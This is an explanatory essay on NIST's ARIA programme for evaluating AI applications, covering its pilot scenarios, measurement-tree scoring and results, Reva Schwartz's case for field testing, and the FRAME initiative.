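Schwartz is a linguist who has evaluated technology for more than 20 years, beginning with machine translation and speech recognition, as she recounts in *Contextual Awareness is All You Need*. She was a forensic scientist at the US Secret Service before she joined NIST. There she led research on AI bias, founded ARIA and was chief architect of the AI RMF Playbook, the framework's online companion, according to a March 2026 interview, *Beyond the Benchmark*. Much of her work was for experts who lacked the "ground truth", or independent record of the right answer, that was available in the face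 recognition tests Tabassi liked to cite.

Schwartz divides bias into the same three kinds that Tabassi used before Congress, but adds that some bias is useful. A film recommender, for example, has to favour some films over others. A single statistic about unequal results therefore cannot show whether a bias is harmful. An organisation also has to know whom the bias affects, in what setting and with what consequences.

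Hall, the professor from George Washington University, also co-owns the company Hall Research. He and Schwartz had already worked together on a 2023 NIST glossary of terms used in trustworthy AI. ARIA's December 2024 design document lists Jain as a NIST associate from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

### How ARIA tests an application

NIST launched ARIA in May 2024 and chose the risks for its pilot from the profile. In *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document*, Schwartz, Waters and colleagues (2024) explain that an evaluator who finds a bad output must also know whether anyone will see it, how they will interpret it, whether they will act on it and what will happen if they do in order to measure the risk. ARIA is a research programme, and Schwartz told AFCEA's question-and-answer column *On Point* that NIST had not designed it for certification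 or oversight.

Asking volunteers to extract weapons information from a chatbot would be dangerous, so NIST uses harmless stand-ins. *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) describes the pilot's three scenarios. In TV Spoilers, a chatbot must discuss a series without revealing anything after a chosen episode, which represents guarding dangerous information. In Meal Planner, it must respect people's diets and allergies, which represents the risk of serving some groups worse than others. Pathfinder, a travel planner, represents confabulation, since a model might invent a landmark or, in an example NIST gave its testers, suggest driving from San Diego to Honolulu.

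Each scenario has guardrails, which a chatbot violates if it releases prohibited content or withholds permitted content. NIST counts withholding because a chatbot could otherwise pass by refusing to discuss television at all.

NIST tests every application at three levels. In model testing, it runs a short script of prompts to confirm that the application works as its developer claims. In red teaming, people try to make the application break its guardrails. In field testing, people use it as they normally would, for example to plan a trip. The human testers see the same interface every time and do not know whose model they are using.

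After each session the testers fill in a questionnaire. Field testers rate the information on scales such as inaccurate to accurate, and say how likely they are to take the recommended trip. Separately, trained annotators who have the rules in front of them read the same dialogues and judge whether the chatbot violated a guardrail and whether its answers were relevant, current and natural. NIST does not tell the annotators which level a dialogue came from, and it instructs them not to guess at anyone's motives.

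### The measurement tree

NIST combines these assessments in a measurement tree. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) defines the tree as nested groups of data, with a function that summarises each group. The individual answers are the leaves. The evaluator groups them by what they are meant to measure, summarises each group, then groups and summarises the summaries until a single score remains at the top, which is all that most AI metrics report.

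An evaluator might use a tree to combine four scores of 1, 3, 2 and 2. Pairing them as (1, 3) and (2, 2) and averaging at each step gives a top score of 2. Taking the maximum at each step instead gives 3. Averaging with the 1 in its own group and the other three scores together gives about 1.67. The top score therefore depends partly on the designer's choices, even when the data are the same. Readers can see those choices in the tree and disagree with them.

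Greenberg and colleagues also prove that trees of the same design have a partial order if the values at each node can be ranked. One application counts as no riskier than another only if it scores no higher at any node. If one application does better in red teaming but worse in field testing, neither ranks above the other, although a leaderboard would still rank them.

In the pilot, NIST converted each answer to a scale from 0 to 10, with 10 as the highest risk. It summarised the answers to each question, then combined the questions into one result for annotators and one for testers. It averaged the two results to score each testing level, except that model testing had only annotators, so its score came from them alone. The overall score was the highest of the three levels. For the Pathfinder application, red teaming scored 3.52 from the annotators' answers and 2.24 from the red teamers'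 own, for an average of 2.88. The other two levels scored lower, so 2.88 was also the overall score.

### What the pilot found

Five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot, according to its final report, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025). NIST (2025) gives example scores for three of them in the report's appendices.

| Risk score out of 10 | Pathfinder | TV Spoilers | Meal Planner |
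|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall (highest level) | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

NIST warns against comparing the columns, because each is a different application doing a different task. Within its own column, the meal planner looked worst on scripted prompts and best with ordinary users. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that users may have missed problems that annotators spotted, that the model may handle isolated automated prompts badly, or that the script may not have resembled real use. One scripted prompt asked for hamburgers and hot dogs, "the more raw, the better", which few people planning a barbecue would type. The pilot cannot show which of these explanations is right.

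The meal planner's score of 6.30 is also fragile, because it came from small samples and depends on NIST's choice to use the highest of the three level scores as the overall score. Averaging them would have given about 4.2.

In TV Spoilers, the median field tester's answer about seeing spoilers converted to a risk of 0, while annotators scored guardrail violations in field testing at 3.26. Users may well have missed some spoilers, since someone who has not seen a series cannot always recognise one. But the annotators also counted permitted information that the chatbot withheld, which the users' question did not cover. The gap could show that users overlook failures only if NIST asked both groups the same question.

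Across the whole pilot, seven annotators made 1,582 annotations on 508 dialogues. Only 62 of these concerned how the conversation developed. In the calibrated results, annotators found guardrail violations in 49 of 267 judgments, or about 18 percent. The pilot included red teamers who were trying to cause violations, so this is not a failure rate for everyday use. For the three example applications, Greenberg and colleagues count 51 red teamers but only 19 field testers.

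NIST did not estimate the uncertainty of the scores, and it decided which questions bore on validity only after testing was over. The scoring method still needs formal validation. The larger problem for studying lasting effects is that the pilot recorded whether testers said they would take the trip, not whether they took it. One session also cannot show whether people grow careless after months of use.

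Schwartz and Hall signed the June 2024 version of the pilot plan. Jain did not, but NIST includes Jain when citing the plan in the final report. All three signed the December design document. Of the three, only Hall is an author of the final report, which came out in November 2025. By then Schwartz had left NIST and co-founded Civitaas Insights, which offers AI testing. In *Branching Out*, Hall also disclosed the Hall Research connection and the use of ChatGPT to draft the text.

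NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* scheduled the first full evaluation for spring 2025, but the November 2025 report covered only the pilot. On 18 September 2026, NIST released a manual for planning ARIA-style evaluations, which Hall wrote with six others.

### The argument of *Reality Check*

*Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) is a position paper that makes the general case for this kind of testing and reports no experiment of its own. Hall and Jain are among its 20 signatories.

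The signatories separate first-order effects, which are a system's immediate outputs, from second-order effects, which are the longer-term consequences of using it. A benchmark gives a model a fixed set of tasks and scores the outputs. But the consequences also depend on what people do with those outputs, which a benchmark doesn't measure. For example, two offices might use the same model to draft contracts. If staff in one check every clause and staff in the other send the drafts straight to clients, the consequences can differ even though the model's benchmark score is the same.

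Schwartz and colleagues also criticize benchmarks because developers tune models to do well on leaderboards, test questions sometimes appear in training data, and most tests of generative AI score one question and answer at a time. The researchers would instead begin by asking the people affected what they want to change and what would probably happen otherwise. Red teaming and field testing would follow, with hundreds or thousands of participants over days or weeks. Evaluators would assign participants at random and conceal details that might sway them.

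The central argument is sound, since a score for outputs cannot establish what people will do with them. Such a score can still narrow the possibilities, because nobody can act on an error that the model never makes. The signatories also offer no evidence that field tests predict long-term effects well. A study of several weeks might show that people stop checking a chatbot's answers, but the loss of a professional skill could take years. The signatories acknowledge that even feedback from thousands of people does not automatically reveal effects on democracy or the workforce.

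### FRAME and the cost of field studies

Schwartz now works on the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), based at Virginia State University. In *Real-World AI Evaluation*, Schwartz and Waters (2026) plan a "testing sandbox" in which large remote panels do realistic tasks with commercial AI systems. Panellists report what they did with the output, including when they worked around it or gave up. Automated scripts run the same tasks. Human-grounded scoring and an AI model then apply the same criteria to both sets of results, which should show where automated testing is misleading. A "metrics hub" would turn the findings into indicators for managers, such as how often people had to redo the AI's work.

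*CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2026) shows how an evaluator might turn a vague worry into something measurable. In its example, a school fears that people will rely too much on a chatbot. The evaluators restate this as teachers and students deferring to the chatbot instead of using their own judgment. They then design classroom tasks, watch whether people review the chatbot's content before using it, and report back to the school, which continues monitoring.

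Neither paper reports a trial. The school is an illustration, as is a transport example in which managers decide which jobs still need a dispatcher. Schwartz and Waters describe FRAME's infrastructure as still in development, so the ARIA pilot remains the closest to a test of the approach. They cite an outside field study of a workplace where AI might have been expected to save time. Researchers there observed employees juggling more tasks and taking on wider jobs, and the work became more intense and fragmented. The study supports the claim that watching people can reveal problems that capability scores don't measure, though it covers only one workplace.

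One objection to field studies is that they are slow and expensive, and hard to compare because each has its own participants and setting. Schwartz and her co-authors concede much of this, and they write in *CIRCLE* that many teams may be unable to sustain such work alone. ARIA's pilot took almost 18 months from the first version of its plan to the final report on seven applications. A second round should be faster because NIST was developing the method as it went, but developers can replace a model more than once in 18 months.

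Schwartz and Waters reply that organisations should share the work. FRAME would recruit and run the panels centrally, and use common scenarios so results are comparable. It would also use records of real behaviour to build simulated users for quicker tests.

Sharing would make testing cheaper for each organisation, although sponsors would still have to pay for it. Common scenarios make comparison easier but lose some of the local detail that justified a field study. The simulated users are the weakest part of the reply. People's habits change as they get used to AI, so FRAME would have to keep checking the simulations against new panels, which would restore some of the expense.

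Schwartz has a commercial interest here too, because Civitaas manages FRAME. Schwartz and Waters say that sponsors can pose questions and fund studies but cannot control methods, analysis or publication. This is a sensible protection against sponsors' influence, but it does less to address the evaluators' own interest in finding that more evaluation is needed.

### A confabulated patient summary

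The profile describes a doctor misled by a wrong AI summary of a patient's records, an example that shows what field testing could add. Suppose the records list a penicillin allergy but the summary says the patient has no allergies.

A hospital following the profile's advice to check a system's sources would compare summaries with the underlying records. It would find the missing allergy and learn how often the tool makes such mistakes, but not how often doctors prescribe penicillin as a result.

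In *Beyond the Benchmark*, Schwartz said of hallucinations that "what really matters is the downstream impact". She wants evaluators to find out whether people accept an output, double-check it or ignore it.

The answer could change which tool a hospital buys. Suppose one tool gets an allergy wrong in four of every 100 summaries, but writes clumsily enough that doctors check its work and catch three of the errors. A rival makes only two errors per 100 summaries, but writes so smoothly that doctors stop checking and miss both. A hospital that compared only error rates would choose the rival, which is more dangerous because it misleads doctors about two patients in 100 instead of one.

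Schwartz's view extends the profile more than it departs from it. NIST had already traced the harm from confabulation to people who believe false content and act on it, listed over-trust as a risk, and suggested field testing. In the 2024 pilot plan, Schwartz and colleagues gave Pathfinder the goal of exploring how confabulations arise and how people perceive them. The profile's advice on checking sources concerns the output, while Schwartz in 2026 considers the user's response more important to measure.

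The hospital would still need the profile's check, because nobody can tell whether a doctor missed an error without comparing the summary with the records. Correcting the tool is also safer than relying on doctors to catch its mistakes, particularly at the end of a long shift.

Studying how doctors respond to false summaries is also difficult, because a hospital cannot knowingly use those summaries to treat real patients. It would have to use invented patients, and doctors may check more carefully when they know they are being tested. Pathfinder avoids the danger by using travel plans, but NIST has not shown that people treat a doubtful itinerary the way a doctor treats a doubtful medical record.
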